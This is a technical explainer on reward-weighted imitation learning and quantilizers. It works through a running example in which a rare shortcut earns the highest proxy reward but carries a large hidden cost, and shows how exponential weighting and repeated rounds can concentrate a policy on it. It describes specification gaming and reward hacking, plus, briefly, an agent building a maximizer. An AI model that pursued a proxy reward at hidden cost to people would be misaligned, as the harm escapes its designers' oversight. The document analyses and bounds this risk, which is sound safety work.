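# Support constraints and density constraints as safety guarantees for reward-weighted imitation

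## Demonstrations, proxy rewards and hidden costs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone else doing it. Typically a person steers a robot or a simulated character with a joystick or keyboard, while software logs the state (the situation) and the action (what the person did) at each time step. A hand-written controller or an already trained program can also provide the demonstrations. The system learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every state.

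Behavioral cloning is the most direct way to obtain such a policy. It uses the logged pairs for supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the training rule for discrete actions from maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the demonstrators' actions. For continuous actions, such as steering angles or joint torques, a common loss is the squared distance between the demonstrator's action and the predicted one.

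Suppose 100 recordings pass through the same state, and the demonstrators turned left in 90 of them and right in 10. The maximum-likelihood policy turns left there with probability 0.9. With enough data and a flexible enough model, cloning discrete actions therefore reproduces each of the demonstrators' actions, including mistakes, at the rate they took it. These rates make up the base distribution D, where D(a) is the probability that the demonstrators take action a in the current state. Papers on offline reinforcement learning call D the behavior policy.

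### Copying the better demonstrations

Plain cloning gives clumsy and skilled demonstrations equal weight. In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) attribute the uneven quality of real robot data to differences in operators' skill, artifacts of remote control and inconsistent procedure. They scored demonstrations by how smooth the motion was and cloned only the smoother ones. On RoboMimic, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, one version of their filter raised success by 16% with one-sixth of the data. On real robots, another version achieved a 20% improvement with half the data.

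The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic form of filtering, which is to rank the recorded attempts by return (the total reward collected during an attempt), keep the top k percent, and clone those. Weighting instead keeps all the data and multiplies each example's term in the loss by a number that depends on its score. *SARM* (2025), which deals with long manipulation tasks such as folding T-shirts, uses a learned reward model to estimate how far each stretch of a recording advances the task, then converts that estimate into a weight between 0 and 1.

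Both methods are now used in large robot models. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares them on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its filter keeps the best-scoring half of the time steps. Its weighting method gives each time step a weight of min(exp(10Δ), 2), where Δ is the quality score of the short chunk of actions that begins at that step, so a score of zero gives a weight of 1. The exponential comes from advantage-weighted regression, an earlier method of the same family.

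Developers of language models use a similar method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares with reinforcement learning. A model writes solutions to a problem, a check discards the wrong ones, and the model trains further on the rest. The model is then its own demonstrator, and D is the distribution of its outputs. Qin and Springenberg (2025), cited in *TailSFT* (2026), describe fine-tuning on curated data as an implicit form of reinforcement learning. This description also fits the robot methods, because selecting demonstrations by score is a way of pursuing a higher score.

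### What the score leaves out

It therefore matters what the score measures. The score is nearly always a proxy reward, a computable number that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a smoothness score doesn't measure whether the arm scraped the table, and a check on final answers doesn't cover how the model reached them.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the true performance of an action as the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer gives the learner, and an implicit reward, which the designer cares about but never writes down. In one test case, the Atari game Video Pinball, a player can score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between the upper-right bumpers and repeatedly nudging the table. Carey made the in-game score the explicit reward and assumed that the designer dislikes this trick, so the implicit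 reward is a fixed penalty for every time step the ball spends between those bumpers. A reinforcement learning agent trained only on the score achieved a high score but poor true performance. The same happened in Carey's two other environments, a car in a valley and a hopping robot.

From here on, a hidden cost is a harm that the proxy reward does not record, measured by a quantity that is never negative. No training method can guarantee anything about a harm that could come from any action and be of any size. Carey therefore adds an assumption about the demonstrators. Stated in terms of cost, it is that the hidden cost averaged over D is at most some number k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but has to get them right in the demonstrations. The assumption is modest because it restricts only the average and leaves open which actions have the hidden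 cost. It is of little use when k is large, meaning that the demonstrators themselves were doing a good deal of harm.

### A running example

Demonstrators might finish a task in one of three ways. Nearly all use an ordinary method, some use a careful method that earns a higher proxy reward, and about one in a thousand takes a shortcut that earns the highest proxy reward but does serious damage that the reward does not measure.

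| Method | Probability under D | Proxy reward | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The demonstrators' average proxy reward is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.099 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1.0, or about 0.53. Their average hidden cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the assumption about the average holds with k = 1. The designers see the two middle columns of the table but not the last, so the shortcut looks to them like the best demonstration in the file.

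Any safeguard has to limit how far a learned policy may depart from D, and researchers measure this departure in several ways. A second policy illustrates these measures. It uses the ordinary method half the time and the careful method the other half, so it never takes the shortcut.

The support of D is the set of actions to which D gives positive probability. Here it contains all three methods, which have probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. A fourth method that no demonstrator uses would have D(a) = 0 and lie outside the support. The half-and-half policy stays within the support. Some authors use a thresholded support, which includes only actions whose probability exceeds a chosen level ε. Setting ε = 0.01 would exclude the shortcut, while ε = 0.0005 would include it.

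The density ratio of an action is the policy's probability of taking it divided by the demonstrators' probability, π(a)/D(a), where π stands for the policy. For the careful method it is 0.5/0.099 ≈ 5.05, which means that the policy uses this method about five times as often as the demonstrators did. For the ordinary method it is 0.5/0.90 ≈ 0.56, and for the shortcut it is 0. The maximum density ratio is the largest of these, 5.05. (Where actions are continuous, probability densities take the place of probabilities, hence the name.)

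The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes the density ratios in a single number, the average of their logarithms over the policy's actions, which here is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5.05 ≈ 0.52. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one, giving 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5.05 − 1 ≈ 1.8. Both are zero if the policy equals D, and both are infinite if the policy ever takes an action outside the support. Because of the logarithm, a large ratio adds much less to the KL divergence than to the chi-squared divergence.

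### Unreliable values and wrong rewards

Much of the work on such constraints comes from offline reinforcement learning. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes this approach as a complement to weighting and filtering that also uses failed attempts, by learning what they led to. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries actions and observes the reward. An offline learner has a fixed dataset and can't try new actions, usually because trials would be expensive or dangerous. From the data it fits a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and it then favors actions with high estimated value. Each estimate depends on others, because the training target for one state is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state.

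The algorithm looks for the best action among all actions, including those that nobody took in that state. For these it has only a neural network's estimates of their value, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and demonstrate it on a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, which only one of them collected. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained offline on a million steps recorded from a trained expert quickly began to take actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. A fixed dataset prevents the agent from trying an overrated action, getting a lower reward than expected and correcting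 the estimate.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same thing with expert data for a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the estimated values were enormous, and more samples did not fix this. They propose a support constraint, which allows the policy to take only actions whose probability under D exceeds a threshold. They deliberately restrict the support "but not the probabilities of the actions lying within" it, because if the demonstrators behave almost at random, a policy that must match their probabilities will too, even where the data contain enough good actions to learn from.

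Later work has largely kept that preference for the loosest constraint that still avoids unfamiliar actions. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, classify the field's methods by what they restrict. In their terms, a density constraint limits a divergence, such as KL, between the policy and D. They prove that under several such limits a policy can beat the demonstrators' return by at most an amount proportional to the square root of the limit, which they count as a disadvantage of density constraints. A support constraint is the least restrictive of the usual choices, which they count as an advantage. They also discuss sample constraints, which allow only the actions recorded in the dataset. They judge all these constraints by return on the recorded reward, which is sensible if one trusts that reward.

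Quantilizers address the case in which the reward itself is wrong. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in 2016. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Such a system could estimate its winnings accurately and still cause a crash, because the crash is not part of what it estimates. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy reward, and its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrators'.

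More data would reduce extrapolation error if they covered the actions in question, but they would not correct a wrong reward. In the running example, a thousand more recordings of the shortcut would confirm that its proxy reward is 1.0, and a learner with a perfect value function would choose the shortcut with more confidence than before.

A policy that always takes the shortcut stays within the support of D, because demonstrators occasionally take the shortcut too. Its value estimate is based on real data, and it earns the highest available proxy reward, 1.0 against the demonstrators' 0.53. Its hidden cost is 1,000, a thousand times the demonstrators' average, and its density ratio on the shortcut is also 1/0.001 = 1,000. An ordinary algorithm can produce this policy. As Carey points out, a quantilizer whose fraction q shrinks toward zero ends up choosing the best-scoring action in the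 support, which here is the shortcut.

Designers who knew about the damage could delete the offending demonstrations or subtract the cost from the reward. Here they know only that the demonstrators' average cost is at most 1. This still limits each action's cost, because an action's probability times its cost cannot exceed the average, but the limit is looser for rarer actions. The ordinary method can have a hidden cost of at most 1/0.90 ≈ 1.1, the careful method at most 1/0.099 ≈ 10.1, and the shortcut up to 1,000. Which constraint rules out the always-shortcut policy without any knowledge of where the cost lies: staying within the support, staying close to D in KL or chi-squared divergence, or capping the density ratio?

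## How reward weighting moves probability within the data

The always-shortcut policy is an extreme case, and reward-weighted imitation usually produces a milder policy. In the running example, simple arithmetic gives the shortcut's probability, which depends on how steeply the weights rise with reward and how many rounds of training the designers run.

### From rewards to weights

In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot arm to learn the motor commands that move its hand along a given path. They considered gradient methods too slow for learning while the robot runs, and random search too likely to produce commands unsuitable for a real robot. Their alternative, reward-weighted regression (RWR), reduces the problem to supervised learning.

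In each round of RWR, the current policy controls the arm with some random noise while software logs each state, command and reward. Each logged command gets a positive weight that grows with its reward. Supervised learning then fits a new policy to the weighted log, and that policy collects the data for the next round.

Peters and Schaal used exponential weights and adjusted their steepness after every round, making them steeper as performance improved. On a small test problem, this adjustment made learning four times as fast. After about two hours of training, a simulated arm with three joints produced commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones.

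*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR; Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) made two main changes. It keeps recordings from earlier rounds in the training data, and it bases the weight on the advantage, which is the return that followed an action minus the average return from that state. A recording with return R in a state with average return V gets the weight exp((R − V)/β), where β is the temperature. A lower temperature makes the weight rise more steeply with the advantage.

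Suppose the running example's demonstrators left 1,000 recordings in the exact proportions of D. The recordings' average proxy reward is 0.53, and at β = 0.1 the weights are as follows.

| Method | Recordings | Advantage | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 665 | 29.6% |
| Careful | 99 | 0.27 | 14.9 | 1,470 | 65.5% |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.47 | 110 | 110 | 4.9% |

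The last step is to find the policy that maximizes the weighted log-likelihood, which is the sum over all recordings of the weight times the log of the probability the policy gives the recorded action. This policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total weight, rather than its share of the recordings as in plain maximum likelihood. The single shortcut recording counts as 110 copies, so the trained policy takes the shortcut 4.9% of the time, while the demonstrators took it 0.1% of the time.

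Within a single state, subtracting V multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the relative weights stay the same. The subtraction matters when one neural network is trained on many states. Without it, states where every action earns a high return dominate the loss, and the network fits the others badly. When Peng and colleagues removed the subtraction, performance dropped noticeably. On a simulated four-legged robot, the full method reached an average return of 5,067, while standard RWR reached 181.

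AWR can also learn from a fixed dataset by skipping data collection. Peng and colleagues tested this on recordings of a million time steps from trained policies, and AWR matched or outperformed the policies that produced the data. They describe AWR in this setting as a weighted form of behavioral cloning.

### The formula behind the weights

The exponential weights follow from an optimization problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy that improves most on the one behind the data, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between the two. They then replace the limit with a penalty, and β becomes the price per unit of divergence. For a single state, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(a) that maximize

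Σ π(a)·r(a) − β · Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/D(a)).

The first sum is the expected proxy reward and the second is the KL divergence. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same number λ for every action that the policy takes:

r(a) − β·ln(π(a)/D(a)) − β = λ.

Solving for π(a) gives D(a)·exp(r(a)/β) times a factor that doesn't depend on the action. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, that factor is one divided by the sum of all such terms:

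π(a) = D(a)·exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ D(b)·exp(r(b)/β).

Peng and colleagues turn this formula into a trainable network by looking for the network whose outputs are closest to the ideal π in KL divergence, which is the one that maximizes the weighted log-likelihood. Training on weighted demonstrations therefore approximately solves the penalized problem without calculating D or Z.

An action with D(a) = 0 stays at zero, because the formula multiplies D(a) by a finite number. The other two descriptions of the method lead to the same result. The KL penalty is infinite for a policy that takes an action no demonstrator took, and an action absent from the recordings has no term in the loss to which a weight could apply. Conversely, an action with positive probability keeps some, since an exponential is never zero. One round of ideal exponential weighting thus leaves the support exactly as it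 was. (A neural network only approximates the ideal solution and can put some probability outside the support.)

### How much a rare action can gain

Dividing the formula by D(a) gives the density ratio:

π(a)/D(a) = exp(r(a)/β)/Z.

Z is the same for every action, so two actions with equal rewards have equal density ratios, even if demonstrators chose one in half of their attempts and the other in one of every million. The action with the highest proxy reward has the largest ratio. In the running example, that action is the shortcut, and its probability depends heavily on the temperature.

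| Temperature β | Ordinary | Careful | Shortcut | Shortcut's density ratio | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.16% | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 29.6% | 65.5% | 4.9% | 49 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 63.5% | 35.0% | 350 | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | about 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 996 | 1.00 |

The fifth column also gives the policy's expected hidden cost, because all the hidden cost in the example comes from the shortcut and the demonstrators' average cost is 1. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the hidden cost from 49 to 350, but it looks like steady progress to the designers because the average proxy reward rises from 0.72 to 0.87. At β = 0.02 the policy does almost as much damage as one that always takes the shortcut.

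Demonstrators took the careful method 99 times as often as the shortcut, but the shortcut's reward is higher by 0.2. Under the formula, the shortcut becomes more likely than the careful method when exp(0.2/β) exceeds 99, which happens when β falls below about 0.044.

A general upper limit on the density ratio follows from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of some exponentials is at least the exponential of their average. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the demonstrators' actions, so it is at least exp(r̄/β), where r̄ is their average reward. Writing r_max for the highest reward, it follows that

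π(a)/D(a) ≤ exp((r_max − r̄)/β).

At β = 0.1, the limit in the running example is exp(0.47/0.1), or about 110, while the true ratio is 49. The limit equals the shortcut's AWR weight in the first table because r_max − r̄ is the advantage of the best action. It is finite whenever the reward is bounded and the temperature is fixed, so exponential weighting does bound the density ratio. But the limit grows exponentially in 1/β, so halving β squares it. At β = 0.05 it is about 12,000, which excludes no policy, since even the always-shortcut policy has a ratio of only 1,000.

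This cap does not depend on how rare the action is. If only one demonstrator in a million took the shortcut, its density ratio at β = 0.1 would be 51, almost the same as before. At β = 0.02 the ratio would be about 182,000, because a smaller probability can be multiplied by more before it reaches 1, and the policy would take the shortcut 18% of the time.

A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 in all their experiments, but their returns were on other scales, so the 35% in the table does not estimate what their settings would do elsewhere. The exponential weight in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, exp(10Δ), corresponds to β = 0.1 on that paper's own quality scale. A designer needs to know the gap between the average reward and the highest one,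 measured in units of β. In the running example, this gap is 4.7 units at β = 0.1 and 23 at β = 0.02.

### Repeated rounds

Peters and Schaal designed RWR to run for many rounds, each weighting data collected by the previous round's policy. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a version that weights by the return itself, which requires positive rewards. It shows that each round multiplies an action's probability by its expected return and divides it by the policy's average return in that state. If the return depends only on the action, as in the running example, the policy after n rounds is proportional to D(a)·r(a)^n.

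| Rounds | Shortcut's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 8.0% | 80 |
| 20 | 46.7% | 467 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 999 |

The first round multiplies the shortcut's probability by 1.9 and the eleventh by only 1.26, because the average reward has risen by then and the shortcut's reward exceeds it by less. A designer who compared each policy only with the previous one would see only small changes, even though after 20 rounds the policy takes the shortcut almost half the time.

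Exponential weights compound in the same way. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so n rounds at temperature β have the same effect as one round at β/n. Five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.02 and bring the shortcut's probability to 99.6%. The cap derived above applies to each round separately, with the previous policy in place of D.

This compounding needs fresh data. Fitting the same recordings with the same weights a second time gives the same policy, so a fixed set of demonstrations allows only one round. When AWR collects its own data, it compounds only partially, because its buffer mixes recordings from many past policies. Peng and colleagues found that a larger buffer made training more stable but could also slow it, since the old recordings keep the mixture closer to past policies.

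Štrupl and colleagues' main theorem is that, as the number of rounds goes to infinity, RWR converges to a policy with the highest possible expected return, a question earlier work had left open. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives every action positive probability and that each round finds the exact solution rather than a neural network approximation. With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the best return shrinks at least geometrically. They also ran the exact update on a small four-room grid where an agent must reach the opposite corner, and it converged smoothly across 100 random starting policies.

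This is reassuring for designers who trust the reward, but with a proxy reward the same theorem guarantees convergence to the shortcut. The demonstrators' probabilities affect only how long this takes. In the running example, the shortcut overtakes the careful method in round 21, and if it were a thousand times rarer, it would do so in round 52. The theorem excludes cases where D gives some actions zero probability, but when the return depends only on the action, D(a)·r(a)^n shows that the policy still converges to the best-scoring action within the support.

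### Lucky returns and states that occur once

So far each action has had one fixed reward. In most tasks the same action can turn out well or badly, and exponential weights then favor risky actions. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worse on average, with a mean reward of 2/3. If the weight is 3 to the power of the return, the safe action always gets a weight of 3. The risky action gets 9 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, an average of 11/3, so training shifts probability toward it. This is a counterexample to Peters and Schaal's claim that this kind of transformation would not change which policy is best. Štrupl and colleagues therefore allow only linear transformations of the reward in their own proof.

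A recording shows one outcome, while the formula requires an expected return. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that using a single recorded return biases the weights, but report that it worked well enough in their experiments. The bias matters more if the proxy reward omits the consequences of a failed gamble. A demonstrator who skips a safety check without causing an accident produces a fast, high-scoring recording, and low temperatures give such recordings most of the weight.

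The opposite problem is that the weights may have no effect. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) prove in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that AWR clones the data when no state occurs with more than one action. The only recorded action in each state then has all of that state's weight, however small that weight is. The one-action condition nearly always holds for robots with cameras, because two images hardly ever match in every pixel.

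Kozakowski and colleagues built a game to show the effect. An agent sees a row of bits and earns a point for each 0 it flips to 1. AWR began to fail with as few as 8 bits, and with 20 to 30 it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. Their method, which samples several actions in each recorded state and weights them by estimated value, still did well with 30 bits.

On real robot data, then, weighting has an effect only to the extent that the network treats similar states alike. If the network distinguished every recorded state, it would take the shortcut only in the one recorded state where a demonstrator had taken it, whatever the temperature. The calculations above better describe a network that generalizes, with D representing what demonstrators did across a group of similar states.

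### Variants and current uses

MARWIL, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018, before AWR, applied exponential advantage weights to a fixed batch of past data. Several later algorithms keep AWR's weighted regression but compute the weight differently. AWAC (2020) learns a value estimate for each action, so the weight depends less on one lucky outcome. Critic-regularized regression (CRR, 2020) uses either exponential weights or a 0/1 filter that keeps only actions whose estimated advantage is positive. Implicit Q-learning (IQL, 2021) trains its value estimates without evaluating any action outside the dataset, then obtains its policy by advantage-weighted regression.

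In the ideal case, the density ratio under any of these methods is the action's weight divided by the average weight. A 0/1 filter gives every action it keeps the same ratio, which is one divided by the fraction of the data it keeps. In the running example, CRR's filter would keep the careful method and the shortcut, which together make up 10% of the data. Both would have a ratio of 10, so the shortcut's probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The filter has no temperature that could raise it further.

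Exponential weights are now common in training vision-language-action models. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) traces this weighting through several families of reinforcement learning algorithms. Its own method scores a recorded action by what happened afterwards and needs no reward labels. *OGPO* (2026) applies AWAC-style weights to its whole dataset and adds plain cloning of the successful demonstrations, which helps keep the robot's movements feasible.

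*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system, a two-armed garment-folding robot. The system placed first of 62 teams in the simulation round of a competition, with a success rate of 79.6%, and second in the real-world final. Larchenko applied the weights through sampling. Training loads each recorded frame with probability proportional to exp(advantage), with advantages clipped to between −2 and 2. This gives the same expected result as weighting the loss, but spends little computation on low-weight frames. The system also used other techniques, and Larchenko ran few controlled comparisons, so the rankings don't show how much the weighting contributed.

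Larchenko chose reweighting because valid actions make up a tiny part of everything a network could output, and methods that push probability away from bad actions tend to push it out of that part. Reweighting methods "never leave the manifold" and only move probability toward good actions that the policy already produces. This argument about support is consistent with the formula, but it places no limit on the density ratio. The folding system also trained in a loop, collecting new attempts with its latest policy and gradually phasing out old ones, and density ratios compound from round to round in this setting. The reward came from the competition's test of a correct fold, so it left out less than most proxy rewards do.

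*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to language models. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a second language model scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the average for that prompt. The first model then trains on its own responses with exponential weights, and the process repeats. GPT-4-Turbo judged the results against a reference. On summarization, the method won 98.3% of comparisons, against 65.9% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 98.1% for fine-tuning on only the best response of each group. On helpfulness, the figures were 92.7%, 72.9% and 88.3%. Exponential weights thus had a modest advantage over the simple filter on helpfulness and almost none on summarization.

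The objective contains two KL penalties. One, with coefficient β, keeps each new policy close to the current one, as in AWR. The other, with coefficient α, keeps it close to a fixed reference, which is the model as it was before this training. With only the first penalty, every round sharpens the policy further. When the second is added and the reward is fixed, the exact solutions converge to the reference distribution times exp(r/α), normalized, which is the formula for a single round at temperature α. If the reference is D and α = 0.1, the shortcut's probability levels off at 4.9%. The practical algorithm also rescales the advantages in each batch, so it follows this calculation only loosely.

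## The quantilizer cost bound and the density ratio behind it

With exponential weights, the largest density ratio depends on the temperature and on the gaps between rewards. With a quantilizer, the designer chooses the largest ratio directly, and the rewards determine only which actions receive it.

### How a quantilizer picks an action

Taylor's quantilizer takes a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks all actions by proxy reward and goes down the ranking until it has covered a total probability of q under the demonstrators' distribution D. It then samples each covered action a with probability D(a)/q, except that the last one may fit only partly within q and gets whatever probability is left. Every action further down gets zero.

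In the running example, the shortcut and the careful method together make up exactly one-tenth of D. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer therefore chooses the shortcut with probability 0.001/0.1 = 1% and the careful method with probability 0.099/0.1 = 99%. Other values of q give the following policies.

| q | Ordinary | Careful | Shortcut | Average proxy reward | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
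| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.56 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.80 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Cloning the top 10% of recordings, the basic form of filtering, aims at the policy in the third row. CRR's 0/1 filter does too in this example, but only by coincidence, because it keeps every action with an above-average reward, however few there are. If the ordinary and careful methods both earned 0.5, only the shortcut would beat the average, and the filter would produce the always-shortcut policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still take the shortcut 1% of the time and fill the other 99% from the two tied methods. A rule that kept every action within 10% of the highest reward would produce the always-shortcut policy even with the original rewards, since only the shortcut scores above 0.9. The quantilizer's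 guarantee depends on cutting the ranking at a fixed share of the demonstrators' probability rather than at a fixed reward.

### The bound and its converse

Write c(a) for the hidden cost of an action. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

Σ π(a)·c(a)
= Σ D(a)·(π(a)/D(a))·c(a)
≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

The second line multiplies and divides each term by D(a), which is possible because a quantilizer only takes actions in the support of D. The third line replaces every density ratio with 1/q, the largest ratio a quantilizer can have, which cannot lower the sum as long as no cost is negative. The remaining sum is the demonstrators' average cost, so the quantilizer's cost is at most 1/q times theirs. For q = 0.1 in the running example, the bound is 10 × 1 = 10, and the actual cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

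The proof does not use the ranking, so the bound holds for any policy that stays within the support, with that policy's maximum density ratio M in place of 1/q. For example, the hidden cost of the policy that exponential weighting produces at β = 0.1 is at most 49 times the demonstrators'.

No smaller multiplier would be safe for all cost functions. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then chooses the hidden costs, subject only to the demonstrators' average being k. The adversary picks the action a* with the largest density ratio, π(a*)/D(a*) = M, and gives it a cost of k/D(a*) and every other action a cost of zero. The demonstrators' average cost is then D(a*) × k/D(a*) = k, while the policy's expected cost is π(a*) × k/D(a*) = M × k. The maximum density ratio is thus the exact worst-case multiplier, so capping it at M is equivalent to guaranteeing that, for every possible hidden cost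 function, the policy's expected cost is at most M times the demonstrators' average.

The running example already uses the cost an adversary would choose against exponential weighting, which is 1/0.001 = 1,000 on the shortcut. Against the policy that alternates evenly between the ordinary and careful methods, the adversary would instead put a cost of 1/0.099 ≈ 10.1 on the careful method, for an expected cost of 5.05. This policy does no damage under the example's actual costs, but designers who don't know the costs can't rely on that. For the quantilizer with q = 0.1, the careful method and the shortcut both have a ratio of 10. The quantilizer's expected cost is 10 however the cost is divided between those two methods, and lower if part of it falls on the ordinary method.

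The policy's action probabilities sum to 1, and so do the demonstrators', so if the ratio is below 1 for one action, it must be above 1 for another. Only exact imitation has M = 1, so no policy can guarantee less hidden cost than the demonstrators incur.

If the policy takes an action that no demonstrator took, the adversary can give that action a cost of any size without changing the demonstrators' average, and no finite multiplier exists. Carey points out that this rules out many methods for continuous actions. The demonstrators' probability of choosing one exact steering angle is zero, so a policy that always outputs a single angle has no guarantee. This includes algorithms that add an imitation score to the reward and pick the action with the highest total. The KL-penalized objective behind exponential weighting is different because its solution keeps sampling from the whole support.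 (A limit on KL or chi-squared divergence does bound the hidden cost, but more weakly than a limit on the ratio itself.)

The same reasoning applies to an action that hands the task to another system. MIRI raises the objection that an agent that seeks only good-enough results might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to get them. For a quantilizer, building a maximizer has some probability under D, like any other action. If one demonstrator in a million would do it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

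### The most reward under a given cap

Many policies satisfy a cap of 10, including exact imitation. Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward of all policies that satisfy a cap of 1/q.

Suppose a policy takes some action less often than the cap allows and gives some probability to a lower-scoring one. Moving a little probability from the lower-scoring action to the higher-scoring one raises the average reward without exceeding the cap. The average reward is therefore at its maximum only when no such move is possible. The resulting policy is the quantilizer's, in which the best-scoring actions all have the highest permitted ratio, the worst-scoring ones have a ratio of zero, and at most one action lies in between (apart from ties).

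Exponential weighting at β = 0.1 earns an average of 0.72 with a worst-case multiplier of 49. A quantilizer with 1/q = 49 takes the shortcut equally often, 4.9% of the time, but otherwise always uses the careful method and earns 0.81. It raises the careful method's ratio from the exponential policy's 6.6 to about 9.6, which doesn't worsen the guarantee because the worst case depends only on the largest ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 earns 0.80, still more than exponential weighting, with about a fifth of the hidden cost. At β = 0.05 the difference nearly disappears because the exponential policy almost never uses the ordinary method, and both policies earn about 0.87 with a multiplier of 350.

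The theorem does not determine q, so a designer has to decide how much proxy reward one unit of hidden cost is worth. In the running example, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 0.27 to the average reward and 9 to the worst-case cost, so it is justified only if a unit of cost is worth less than about 0.03 of reward. Lowering q further to 0.001 adds another 0.20 to the reward and 990 to the cost, which is justified only if a unit of cost is worth less than about 0.0002. Between these two thresholds, q = 0.1 is the best of the three values. Above 0.03, the designer should copy the demonstrators (q = 1).

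The blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019), also by Carey, gives the general rule that quantilizing beats imitation if some fairly common actions score much better than average. If all actions score about the same, departing from D risks more hidden cost and gains nothing.

The optimality result also assumes that designers know nothing about the cost beyond its average. A designer who suspects that the highest scores come from cheating could leave out the top 0.1% of the ranking and sample from the rest of the top tenth. In the running example, this policy always uses the careful method and does no damage. It is slightly worse by the theorem's standard, with a worst-case multiplier of 10.1 instead of 10 and a reward of 0.800 instead of 0.802, and it is the better choice only if the suspicion is correct.

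### Hidden benefits

The proof requires that costs are never negative, but demonstrators may also do good that the reward omits, which would count as a negative cost. Suppose the ordinary method keeps the workspace tidy, a hidden benefit worth 10, and the shortcut's damage is 10,000 instead of 1,000. The demonstrators' net hidden effect is 0.90 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −1, the same average as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses this benefit because it drops the ordinary method, and it takes the shortcut 1% of the time. Its expected hidden effect is −100, ten times the loss of 10 that the bound would permit if k were 1.

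Carey works out what remains of the guarantee in such cases. He lets the hidden effect of an action be positive or negative and assumes that its average under D is at least −k. The best guarantee then depends on what else limits the effects. Here c is the largest possible benefit or harm of a single action.

| Limits on hidden effects | Policy with the best guarantee | Largest expected hidden loss |
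|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most c, harm unlimited | A quantilizer | k/q + (1/q − 1)·c |
| Harm at most c, benefit unlimited | Always the best-scoring action, or exact imitation | c or k |
| No limit on either | Exact imitation | k |

The first row is Taylor's original bound when c = 0. With c = 10, k = 1 and q = 0.1, the same row gives 10 + 9 × 10 = 100, which is the loss in the tidy-workspace example.

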